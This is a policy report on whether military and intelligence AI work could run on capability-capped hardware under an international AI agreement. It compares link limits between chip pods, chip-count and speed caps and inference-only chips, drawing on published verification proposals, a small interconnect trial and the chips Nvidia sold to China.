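# Whether Military and Intelligence AI Could Run on Capability-Capped Hardware

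## What a hardware cap on exempted defense computing would be

Proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence usually seek to limit training, the process that produces a model, by regulating the hardware it uses. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized processors, called AI chips, working together for months. Only a few firms make these chips, so a treaty body could in principle count them, locate them and check what they are used for. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP, and a treaty would set its limit in the same unit.

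Armed forces and intelligence agencies own AI chips but do not admit foreign inspectors to their computer rooms. An agreement restricting AI training could therefore include an exempted defense pool, meaning the military and intelligence computers whose workloads nobody inspects. An unconditional exemption would defeat the agreement, because a state could move its forbidden training into the pool. A capability cap is meant to prevent this. It is a built-in or installed limit on what the hardware can do, tight enough to rule out frontier-scale training, meaning a run as large as those behind the most capable current models. Whether defense missions could be carried out under such a cap depends a good deal on which cap is used.

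### Why inspection fails at classified sites

Checking a limit on training means looking at things that a defense ministry keeps secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists what the operator of a large data center would have to declare: the weights of its models (the numbers that make up a trained model), the training data, the records of use and the code. The verifier then checks the declarations, for instance by rerunning part of the computation. Commercial laboratories treat this information as trade secrets, but an intelligence agency's training data may be intercepted messages, and its records of use show what its analysts want to know.

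*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) treats this as an instance of an old tradeoff between transparency and security. An inspector who visits a base to count nuclear weapons also learns about the base. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, in part because useful inspections would have exposed the civilian biotechnology industry. With AI, even the location of the chips is sensitive, because a military that counts them as part of its strength will not want a rival to know where they all are.

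Inspectors would learn much less from the hardware itself. Harack and colleagues point out that a person walking past racks of AI chips learns little of value, unlike a person walking past an advanced weapon. They also stress that proving a negative is hard. To show that no forbidden training took place in a closed building over a year, a state would have to account for everything that did take place there. With a cap, it would only have to show that the machines in the building could not have done such training, and inspectors can check that by examining the equipment, without seeing any workload.

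An alternative approach would need no exemption. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a second, tamper-resistant processor that can report on the chip's work or block some of it. The paper suggests that military data centers could use such chips while cut off from all outside networks, releasing only a minimal statement of compliance. If that worked, states could keep full-strength hardware and still prove that they had obeyed the rules. But Baker and colleagues expect monitoring devices on or beside the chips to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. An agency would also have to let a jointly vetted processor read its classified work, so this approach requires more trust than a cap on cables or on the number of chips.

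### What training and use ask of the hardware

Four properties matter: how fast a chip does arithmetic, how much memory it has and how quickly it can read it, how fast the links between chips are, and how many chips there are. An example using a model with 100 billion weights and Nvidia's H100 as the standard chip shows how differently the stages of a model's life depend on these properties. The H100 does roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training and has 80 gigabytes of memory. If real work uses 40% of that speed, one chip delivers about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year.

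Pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, is the first and usually the largest stage. It depends on all four properties at once more heavily than any other stage does. The usual rule of thumb is that it takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). With 10 trillion tokens, the example model needs 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 475 chips working for a year. Training also stores corrections and running averages alongside the weights. At about 16 bytes per weight, this takes 1.6 terabytes, which fills the memory of 20 chips before any work begins. The chips must also exchange data constantly. Each group of chips works through its own share of the data, and all the groups must combine their corrections before the next step can start, so slow links leave chips idle.

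Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialized set of data. It takes the same arithmetic per token as the original training but uses far fewer tokens. Fine-tuning the example model on 100 million tokens, or several hundred books, takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP. This can be done on a single pod, which is a group of chips with fast links to one another, large enough to run a big model. Harack and colleagues put the usual size of a pod at dozens to hundreds of chips and cite a 72-chip rack from Nvidia. Seventy-two chips as fast as the H100 would finish the job in about 35 minutes.

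Reinforcement learning falls between the two. The model produces many attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights based on the scores. Producing the attempts is much of the work, and separate pods can do it without communicating with each other, as long as they periodically receive the updated weights. A small run can fit in one pod for a few hours, while a frontier laboratory may use about as much computing for this stage as for pre-training.

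Inference means running a finished model without changing its weights. It takes about two operations per weight for each token, a third of what training takes, and the example model fits on three chips at 16-bit precision. The chips must read all the weights from memory to generate a token. With few users, memory speed therefore limits output speed, and the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Serving more users requires more copies of the model, but the copies do not need to communicate, so an agency can expand its inference almost without limit by adding unconnected pods.

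Edge deployment puts the model on a device in the field, such as a drone. Battery, weight and heat already limit such a device to a small chip and a small model, which engineers train elsewhere and copy onto it. A cap designed for data centers would have little effect on the device.

### Four kinds of cap

A cap on chip speed limits how many operations each chip can do per second, or restricts the chip to low-precision arithmetic that is good enough for running a model but causes trouble when training one. The purpose is to make large training runs take too long. Inference should slow down little, because memory is often the bottleneck there. But an agency with chips at a tenth of the speed can buy ten times as many, so a speed cap has to come with a limit on the number of chips or the links between them, or with a price high enough to have the same effect. The slower chips that American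 firms have sold to China are the closest thing to a trial of a speed cap.

A link limit restricts the data that may pass between one pod and everything outside it, without changing the chips themselves. Harack and colleagues describe a "fixed set" version, in which a few dozen chips exchange data freely with each other but have only one slow connection to the outside, perhaps as slow as a megabit per second. This should stop any training run that spreads over many pods, while still allowing fine-tuning inside a pod and inference on any number of pods. How much protection the limit gives depends on the treaty's ceiling. Seventy-two chips of the H100's speed produce about 9 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, which is less than a thousandth of a 10^27 FLOP ceiling. But if the ceiling were 10^24, a single pod could exceed it in about 13 months without using its outside connection, and newer chips would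 get there sooner.

A cap on the number of chips is the easiest to understand and to count, but it is also the bluntest. If the whole pool, working on nothing else, must need at least a year to reach the ceiling on training compute, it could hold about 80 H100s for a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, about 800 for 10^25, and about 80,000 for 10^27. A pool of 80,000 chips would leave room for almost any defense use one can name, but 80 chips would run only 26 copies of the example model for an entire defense establishment. Unlike a link limit, a chip cap restricts training by also reducing the number of chips available to analysts.

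The remaining option is a chip built only for inference, which should prevent all training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but run finished models without restriction. This is the most restrictive of the four options for an agency that wants to adapt models to its own secret data. It is also the hardest to define, because training and inference both consist largely of multiplying large tables of numbers. A designer would have to make training impractical in some other way, such as by limiting the chip's memory or precision, or by fixing the weights permanently in the circuit. Aarne and Petrie offer a version that relies on control instead of design, in which their second processor could restrict a chip to running approved models or block large training runs unless the user has authorization.

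A determined government might get around any of these caps. Harack and colleagues warn that an operator could easily rewire a link-limited pod, so inspectors would have to monitor its physical configuration even if they never saw its workload. A government could also use chips outside the pool. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that if a state actively hides its facilities, nobody can rule out secret ones with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and that 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container with no noticeable cooling outside. These enforcement problems are serious, but they are separate from the question of what defense missions need, so the rest of this report assumes that the caps hold and that the exempted pool contains no other chips.

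### What the published proposals contain

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals measure by measure. Limits on the bandwidth or delay of links are the most common of the relevant caps, appearing in five proposals: Harack and colleagues' report, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and the draft treaty in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Only the last two also restrict the speed or precision of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and the draft treaty include caps on chip production, which would limit the world's supply rather than any one user's holdings. The comparison has no category for inference-only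 chips or military sites.

Some proposals limit the total speed of a cluster, which in effect caps the number of chips. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit anything above 10^19 operations a second, or about 10,000 H100s; Aguirre's limit is ten times higher. The proposed limits on a single training run vary more. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues above 10^25, and both Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues above 10^27. These limits would affect a defense ministry very differently. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, so the lowest limit would prohibit repeating even that run.

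The draft by Scher and colleagues also forbids concentrations of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could hold five copies of the 100-billion-weight model and would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. This limit already caps the capability of uninspected hardware for everyone, and an exempted defense pool of any useful size would be an exception to it.

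Harack and colleagues come closest to the idea of capped hardware for defense sites, although its parts are scattered through their report. One part is an initial exemption: a state could ask to have a small number of workloads or sites excused from some kinds of scrutiny, under a quota that might tighten over the years. They note that rivals would learn something from the size of the request, such as what share of a country's computing goes to military AI. Another part is a sealed shipping container with one or more pods inside, which both sides check in a controlled facility before the owner moves it to a secret location. They add that militaries will probably tolerate only coarse checks on where their chips are, so limiting the scale of military training would need some other method. Combining the exemption, the container and the fixed-set link limit would give roughly a capped defense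 pool, except that Harack and colleagues' containers keep sending out evidence about what the chips are doing. They call the containers highly speculative, and they are unsure whether militaries would accept any detailed commitments about their computations, which a cap would not require.

Baker and colleagues, writing about arms control, list a restriction on frontier models specialized for military purposes among the rules their methods could verify. They caution that such a rule may be weak because small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications, so a military could do much of what it wants below the threshold. The same observation supports capping an exempted pool, since the military could still do much of its work under the cap.

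### Two answers

One view is that defense agencies mostly use models and seldom need to create them. An agency that wants to find vehicles in satellite images, translate intercepts or summarize reports needs a good model, its own data and enough chips to serve its staff. The model can come from a commercial laboratory or a public release, and someone can carry the weights into the classified building on a disk. The agency can then fine-tune it in hours inside one pod. Analysts notice the quality of the answers and the wait for them, and neither depends on whether the building could also have trained the model from scratch. Since the agreement also bars rivals from training above the ceiling, a defense ministry gives up little by lacking the machines to do so. On this view, a well-chosen link limit hardly hinders the armed forces at all, and a government that refuses it reveals something about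 its intentions.

The opposing view is that states will insist on the capacity to train, even if no present mission requires it. Training determines what a model knows and what it will refuse to do. A state that cannot train depends on a supplier who can withdraw the product, attach conditions to its use (as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic) or pass on a hidden flaw. Some secret data may be useful only in bulk during pre-training, and no agency will take it to an inspected site for that. Reinforcement learning on classified tasks could come to need more compute than a pod provides. Agreements also collapse. Aarne and Petrie describe how an early lead in AI could compound until others have no practical way to catch up. A general staff that believes this will want machines that can start training on the day the treaty fails, and will think that relying on capped hardware gives a head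 start to whoever cheated.

The claims about missions can be checked case by case against the hardware agencies use and the work they do on it. The claim about insurance is harder to settle, because a state may want frontier-scale capacity that it has no plan to use. The best evidence on that point is probably what governments ask for when they buy computers.

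## The proposed limit on data links between groups of chips

The link limit fits the view that armed forces mostly use models and seldom create them, because it does not reduce the performance of individual chips. Researchers have also developed the proposal in some detail, with a numerical example in 2024 and a small trial on real chips in 2026. Neither was designed for military sites, but the same arithmetic applies there.

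### From the fixed set to a network switch

The fixed-set version of the link limit comes from a 2024 proposal by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it might work. Each chip could connect only to the others in its pod. A tamper-resistant component would check the connections, and the chips would stop working if someone altered their built-in software or attached another chip.

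The limit would complicate repairs. Chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators have to replace some, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether a replacement can be registered securely. An intelligence agency might have to ask an outside body to approve each repair, or else accept that its pods will shrink as chips fail. The paper also describes a looser version, in which every chip has a cryptographic identity and exchanges data with a limited number of others, and a regulator can raise or lower that number. This would make repairs easier, but few defense ministries would let an international regulator control a setting that could disconnect their computers.

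Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose putting the limit in the network equipment instead of the chips, using a physical switch with two positions. In one, the pod communicates with the outside at a normal data-center speed, around 400 gigabits a second. In the other, it is limited to about one megabit a second, 400,000 times slower. Inspectors would make random visits, and cameras would monitor the switch. The equipment would work with chips that a military already owns, and Scher and Thiergart think it could be ready in under two years. They also suggest a metal enclosure around each pod to block hidden radio links. Some classified computer rooms already have such enclosures for other reasons.

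Moving the limit into the network also makes it easy to undo. A state that leaves the agreement can replace the network equipment and reconnect its pods without buying new chips. Scher and Thiergart count this as both an advantage and a weakness. It partly addresses the worry that an agreement may collapse and leave a country with useless hardware, since the country's chips would be as good as anyone's. But a rival would worry about how quickly those full-strength chips could be put to use.

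### Gradients and tokens

Pods combine their corrections during training by sharing gradients. A gradient is a list with one number for every weight, showing which way to change that weight to reduce the model's errors and how strongly the errors would respond. If each pod corrected its copy of the model using only its own gradient, the copies would drift apart, leaving the operator with a hundred poorly trained models instead of one good one. So at every training step, all the pods send out their gradients, receive the average, and make the same correction. Each message is about as large as the model itself.

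Inference doesn't change the model's weights, so there are no gradients to average, and only questions and answers cross the pod's boundary. Both are sent as tokens, each represented by the number of an entry in the model's vocabulary. Llama 3.1, a family of models that Meta released openly in 2024, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, so 17 bits are enough to identify any of them. Ten times as many weights would make a model's gradients ten times as large but wouldn't increase the size of its tokens.

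### The sums for Llama 3.1

Scher and Thiergart base their example on the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights. Meta did most of the model's training on groups of 128 H100s, so Scher and Thiergart set the pod size at 128 H100s.

At 16 bits per number, one gradient for this model takes about 810 gigabytes. A step of Meta's training run lasted about 6.2 seconds. To keep up with the others, a pod must therefore send about 131 gigabytes per second and receive the same amount.

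The estimate for inference starts from Meta's measurements on 16 chips, which read about 5,000 tokens a second. Scaled up to 128 chips, this is 40,000 tokens, or 85 kilobytes, a second. Generating text is slower. The same 16 chips produced about 1,000 tokens a second, which would be 17 kilobytes a second for 128 chips. Even at the higher inference rate, the gradients need about 1.5 million times as much capacity as the tokens.

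The real margin is much smaller, because researchers have found ways to train with less communication. Scher and Thiergart assume that a determined developer could make each exchange a hundred times smaller and a hundred times less frequent. Training would then require 13.1 megabytes a second, about 150 times the token traffic. They call this adjustment rough and a large source of error.

The proposed limit is 125 kilobytes (one megabit) a second, chosen to slow even low-bandwidth training about a hundredfold. The limit has to be below the 13.1 megabytes a second that such training uses and above the 85 kilobytes a second that inference uses at full load. Because that inference load is already two-thirds of the limit, almost all of the safety margin is on the training side.

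Under the proposed limit, an ordinary exchange of gradients during a training run would take 75 days in each direction. One of the reduced exchanges would take 18 hours, compared with about 10 minutes of computing between exchanges, so the chips would be idle 99% of the time. A run spread over 128 such pods, or more than 16,000 chips, would progress only about 1.2 times as fast as a run on a single pod.

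Developers can also split a model by layers, with each pod holding some of them and passing its intermediate results to the next. This requires less traffic than exchanging gradients, but still at least a thousand times more than sending tokens alone. Scher and Thiergart work through a case with 128 pods and a model designed to keep the intermediate results small. The one-megabit link would let through 12.5 tokens a second. Even if better methods raised this a hundredfold, the run would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's, which processed 2.6 million tokens a second.

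The inference figure is probably the weakest. It assumes that 128 chips working together produce eight times as much output as 16, but throughput per chip changes with the size of the pod, and little public data on large inference clusters existed in 2024. Scher and Thiergart offer the one-megabit limit as a demonstration and say that setting a real one would require help from AI developers.

### A trial on four chips

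Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tried the idea on real machines in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Scher supervised the project, so it is not an independent test of his proposal. The experiment used two computers (nodes) in Microsoft's Azure cloud, connected by an ordinary 100-gigabit network cable. Each had two A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. A small program on each node recorded how much data passed between them, and the researchers compared the traffic from permitted and forbidden kinds of work.

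The forbidden work was training a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and a second small model of a different design. Both runs sent an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the nodes. The permitted work was inference with three models, one each for text, images and five-second videos. Text produced about 10 kilobytes a second, some 200,000 times less than training. Images came closest to the limit, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second when the system received one request every two seconds. Videos caused less traffic than images because they took so long to compute.

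Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a limit of one megabyte per second, which is eight times the one megabit per second in the earlier example. Low-communication training cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but the monitor still detected the training.

Scher and Thiergart had worried that a link limit might rule out generating images and video, and the trial was meant in part to settle this. All three kinds of inference stayed under one megabyte a second, but the cluster had only four chips. If all four were generating images, a pod of 128 chips working at the same rate per chip would send out more than 22 megabytes a second, far above either limit. This might not matter to an intelligence agency, which has more need to analyze images than to generate them, but it would affect a unit that generates synthetic images to train its recognition software.

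Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their hardware bears little resemblance to a real data center. Real inference clusters often use dozens of chips across many nodes to run models too large for one or two chips. The trial also left out techniques these clusters use to speed up inference, the experimental work that takes up much of a laboratory's computing, and non-AI uses of AI chips, such as weather simulation. The monitor ran as ordinary software on the computers it was checking, so the owner could easily have falsified its readings, and a working version would need secure hardware. These limitations are good reasons to distrust the exact threshold, but they matter less for the basic finding, because a gap of 200,000 to one leaves room for a lot of error.

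One caveat is that the contrast between training and inference holds mainly for pre-training, where every weight changes at every step. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, and some kinds of fine-tuning change only a small part of the model, so both can run more easily over slow links. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether the limit would stop them. This is a gap in the cap for a treaty body, but a defense ministry that wants to adapt models to its own work might see it as a reason to accept the cap.

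### Getting the model into the pod

A pod must load a model's weights before it can run the model. The weights are as large as a gradient, so a link too slow for training is also too slow for loading. Scher and Thiergart point out that Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to pass through a one-megabit-per-second link. At one megabyte a second, it would take more than nine days. In the trial, which was on a smaller scale, loading a model for permitted work also exceeded the limit.

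The two-position switch is meant to deal with this. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing the fast connection at intervals, for instance once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits a second, the whole model would transfer in 16 seconds. This schedule would suit an office that changes its model a few times a year. A unit with an urgent correction to install might have to wait two days, unless it made the correction inside the pod. An agency could also store several models on disks within the pod and switch between them without using an outside link. Ten models of this size would take up about eight terabytes, which is little storage for a data center.

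But under the exception, a transfer of 810 gigabytes every 48 hours averages 4.7 megabytes a second, about 37 times the limit of one megabit a second. If the fast connection worked in both directions, it could carry a lot of training traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that loading a model, unlike training, moves data in only one direction. They suggest counting total traffic over a longer period, permitting occasional bursts, or sending the weights through a server that the inspectors trust, which would analyze them before letting them in. The trusted server is a poor fit for an exempted defense pool, because the inspectors' machine would examine secret weights, which the exemption is meant to prevent.

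Limiting only outgoing data would be a better fit. Training across several pods requires each pod to send as well as receive, so restricting one direction is enough. Scher and Thiergart mention this possibility for models that take in images or other media but produce only text. Weights, documents, pictures and video could then enter a pod at full speed. This suits intelligence work, where a large volume of raw material goes in and a short report comes out. It would also leave a wider margin, since outgoing text in the Llama example is only 17 kilobytes a second, about 770 times less than the figure for low-communication training, instead of 150 times less.

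Defense sites may adopt restrictions like these even without a treaty. For national security work, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends buildings that only run finished models and have limited connectivity, fixed software and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. The purpose is to stop foreign governments from stealing or manipulating the models. RAND concedes that these constraints make the design unsuitable for general use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that Anthropic, the American AI company, already limits outgoing traffic to help protect its model weights from theft. A ministry that follows this sort of advice will lose little more under a treaty limit on outgoing data.

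### What one pod can train in a year

A link limit has no effect on training that stays inside a pod. The obstacle to such training is time, not memory. The pod's 128 H100s have about 10 terabytes of memory between them, and training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 6.5 terabytes at 16 bytes per weight.

At 40% of their top speed, the 128 chips together perform about 5 × 10^16 operations a second, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP a year. The Llama figures lead to the same total. One of Meta's pods processed about 131,000 tokens every 6.2 seconds, or some 670 billion a year. At six operations per weight for each token, that is also 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, which would have taken a single pod more than 22 years.

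Outside estimates put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and that of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In a year, one pod would supply about 8% of GPT-4's training compute and 0.3% of Grok 4's.

Newer hardware can do more with fewer chips. In a 72-chip rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each chip performs roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. The table assumes that both kinds of pod reach 40% of their top speed and do nothing else all year.

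| | 128 H100s | 72-chip Blackwell rack |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP in one year | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Share of GPT-4 | 8% | 11% |
| Share of Grok 4 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | 7 months | 5 months |
| Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | 6 years | 4 years |
| Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | over 600 years | over 400 years |

Some developers train partly in 8-bit arithmetic, which could nearly double the figures for both.

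A pod could train a better model than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests, because training methods have improved. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4, and is better at mathematics and programming. A pod of H100s could do that much computing in two and a half years, and a Blackwell rack could do it in less than two. With enough skill and data, a ministry could therefore train its own model of early-2025 quality inside a single capped pod, though the model would be well behind the frontier by the time it was finished.

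A treaty with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP could not allow pods of either size. A pod would have to be limited to about 30 Blackwell chips, less than half a rack, to stay below that total for a full year. Under a higher ceiling, a single pod would take years to reach the limit, and the restriction on links would stop a state from combining its pods. An agency with a hundred pods could do a hundred separate training runs in a year, each the size one pod can manage, but not one run a hundred times larger.

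### Faster chips and a narrower margin

The token traffic in the 2024 example works out to about 310 tokens a second per chip, which is now far too low for the best equipment. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite measurements by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, of up to about 10,000 tokens a second per chip for DeepSeek-R1. Some of the increase comes from the model's design, which uses only a fraction of its 671 billion weights for each token, and the rest comes from better chips and software.

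Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a node of 72 chips would need to pass 1.4 megabytes a second, at two bytes per token. That is more than the limit of one megabyte a second that they propose, and more than eleven times the one megabit a second that Scher and Thiergart suggest. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit is lower than their estimate because they took it from experiments in which four older chips ran small models and produced far less text.

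Training traffic has not risen along with token traffic. If steps take about ten seconds, as the 2026 post assumes, a pod training DeepSeek-R1 would have to send about 134 gigabytes a second, almost the same as in the Llama example. If a developer could again make the exchanges a hundred times smaller and a hundred times less frequent, the pod would have to send 13.4 megabytes a second, only about nine times the token traffic. In the 2024 example, the ratio was about 150.

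With a ratio of nine, no limit can slow low-communication training a hundredfold without also slowing inference. If the treaty allows 1.5 megabytes a second, which is enough for full-speed inference, this training slows only about ninefold. Training does slow a hundredfold if the treaty keeps the limit at one megabit a second, but the rack can then use less than a tenth of its capacity for inference.

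These figures are rough, and 10,000 tokens a second is at the high end. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) assumes 2,000 tokens a second per chip for a large inference cluster. At that rate, a rack of 72 chips would need about 290 kilobytes a second, which is less than one megabyte but more than one megabit.

The format of the answers can matter more than the speed of the chips. Commercial services usually send each token as soon as the model produces it, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the packaging around each one adds about 200 bytes. The token itself needs about two bytes. A rack producing 2,000 tokens a second per chip would send almost 29 megabytes a second, which is more than low-communication training would need. An agency under a link limit would have to remove the packaging inside the pod and restore it outside,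 or send each answer in one piece. Neither is difficult, but software bought from a commercial supplier might need some rewriting.

Scher and Thiergart think that text could probably be compressed to less than one bit per token. At one bit, even the rack running DeepSeek-R1 at full speed would need only 90 kilobytes a second, and the margin would be back to about 150. One bit per token seems optimistic for ordinary use. Standard file compression would probably do little better than halve the size of the text, which would bring the rack under one megabyte a second but still far above one megabit. Compressing the text further would take a language model on each side of the link, both predicting the text so that only the information they failed to predict had to be sent, and running these models would also take computing power.

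Making the pods smaller also works, since half as many chips produce half as many tokens and do half as much training in a year. Scher and Thiergart suggest this when an operator wants faster inference, though very large models run less efficiently on fewer chips. They also expect negotiators would have to revise the limits as training methods change. If the treaty defined a pod's size by a number of chips, that number would also need revising as chips improve. A 128-chip limit based on the H100 would permit two and a half times as much training with Blackwell chips, and keeping the original training budget would mean cutting the pod to 51 chips.

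## The reduced-performance chips sold to China

American export controls are the only large test of what people can do with capped AI chips. No treaty has yet imposed a hardware cap, and the trial of a link limit used only four chips. Since October 2022 the United States has barred the sale to China of AI chips above certain performance thresholds, and Nvidia has responded by designing chips that fall just below them. Chinese companies have trained and run large models on these chips, and Chinese military units have asked for some of them by name.

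### Three chips and the rules behind them

The rules of October 2022 covered only chips that were both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia therefore kept the H100's full speed in AI arithmetic, slowed its links to other chips, and sold the result in China as the H800. A year later the United States dropped the test for links and judged chips mainly by their arithmetic speed, so slower links no longer exempted a chip. Nvidia then produced the H20, which has fast links and ample memory but less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed.

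The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Nvidia did not design it for China, and American companies bought it in large numbers. The United States began licensing it for sale to China in January 2026, when Nvidia already had faster chips on sale.

The table compares the three with the H100, using commonly quoted specifications. Link speeds count traffic in both directions.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 |
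|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 990 | 990 | 148 | 990 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Links inside a server (gigabytes a second) | 900 | 400 | 900 | 900 |

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200, which roughly matches the table.

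### How DeepSeek trained on slower links

In December 2024 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that anyone could download. It performed about as well as leading American models of the time. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or 57 days on the whole cluster, and 2.664 million of those hours were for pre-training. DeepSeek-R1 is the same model with more reinforcement learning.

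The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. At six operations per weight, pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This rule omits some of the work of relating tokens to one another. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the company, gives a full count of 250 billion operations per token, which raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24. Each H800 performed 385 trillion useful operations a second, by the stricter of two counting methods, and 2.664 million chip-hours at that speed also comes to 3.7 × 10^24. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas and estimates 2.9 × 10^24.

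The run therefore used about three times the lowest compute ceiling in the published treaty proposals, 10^24 FLOP. A Chinese company had trained a model that competed with the best available despite the cap on links between chips.

It did force the company to redesign its software. A common way to train large models is to split each multiplication among several chips, which must then constantly exchange partial results. Zhao and colleagues avoided this during training because it was inefficient on the H800's slower links. Instead, they placed different layers, and different parts of each layer, on different chips. The chips still spent about as much time communicating as computing, so the engineers made the two happen at once. They also designed the model to send each token's data to at most four servers, and they used up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

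With these changes, the H800s ran at 39% or 44% of their top speed, depending on how this is calculated, a normal rate for a large training run on H100s. The link cap seems to have added more to DeepSeek's engineering work than to its computing time. DeepSeek's engineers were unusually skilled, and a defense ministry's might not do as well, but the company has since published much of the software.

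DeepSeek was probably limited more by the number of chips it had than by the links between them. Zhao and colleagues report that their network could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" held the cluster to just over 2,000. The published cost of the final training run, $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Developing a comparable model from scratch would therefore have taken more computing than the final run used.

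The H800's cap is very different from the link limit of one megabit a second that Scher and Thiergart proposed. The export rule slowed the links between the eight chips inside a server but not the network between servers. DeepSeek made up for some of the loss by giving each server eight network cards, one per chip, each able to carry 400 gigabits a second. A treaty link limit would restrict only what passes between pods. Sixteen of DeepSeek's servers would make up a pod of 128 chips, and their network cards together could send about 51 terabits a second, roughly 50 million times the proposed limit.

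Under that limit, DeepSeek could not have completed its training run. Each training step took about 20 seconds, but if the company had spread the work over pods of 128 chips, with a copy of the model in each pod, sending one full set of 16-bit gradients out of a pod would have taken 124 days, more than twice as long as the entire run. Low-communication methods would have reduced the delay but not removed it. DeepSeek's success is therefore good evidence against a mild cap on links inside servers, but it is almost no evidence about a severe cap between pods.

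### Why the H20 is good at inference

The H20 comes much closer to a chip that can run models but not train them. Memory speed is the main limit on inference when a model has few users, and the H20's memory is slightly faster than the H100's.

Three H20s can read all the weights of the 100-billion-weight example model about 60 times a second, and three H100s about 50 times, so a single user would get answers a little faster from the H20s. Both would be slower in practice, but the H20s should still be faster.

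Serving many users at once favors the H100, because a chip can read each weight once and use it for every user's request. In this simple model, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at around 37 simultaneous requests, while the H100 can handle almost 300. An office with a few dozen analysts would hardly notice the difference, but a central service for an entire army would need considerably more H20s than H100s.

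The H100 also has an advantage in reading long documents. The model already has the whole text, so it can process many tokens together, and its speed is again limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic. Suppose an analyst gives the 100-billion-weight model 100,000 tokens of intercepted messages to summarize. If the chips reach 40% of their top speed, three H100s will read the messages in about 17 seconds and three H20s in almost two minutes. The delay matters little for one report, but an intelligence agency that wants to read everything it collects would need between six and seven times as many H20s as H100s. A speed cap therefore affects mass processing of intercepts much more than conversation with a model.

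The cap also made training more expensive but not impossible, because a developer could compensate for slower chips by using many more of them. Assuming the same efficiency, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to finish its pre-training in the same 54 days. The H20's links to other chips were not slowed, so connecting that many would have depended mainly on money and supply.

Reinforcement learning is an exception, since much of the computation goes into generating attempts at a task. Zhao and colleagues describe the speed of this step as a critical bottleneck. An agency could use H20s to generate attempts at a classified task and a smaller group of faster chips to adjust the model's weights. This would make a speed cap less restrictive for a defense ministry, and a treaty body would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

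### The H200 and a limit on quantity

The January 2026 policy relies on conditions of sale instead of slower hardware. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that sales of each chip to China may not exceed half of the total sold for use in the United States. Exporters must have the chips tested in an American laboratory, where the government also collects a 25% fee, and certify that military users will not have access to them.

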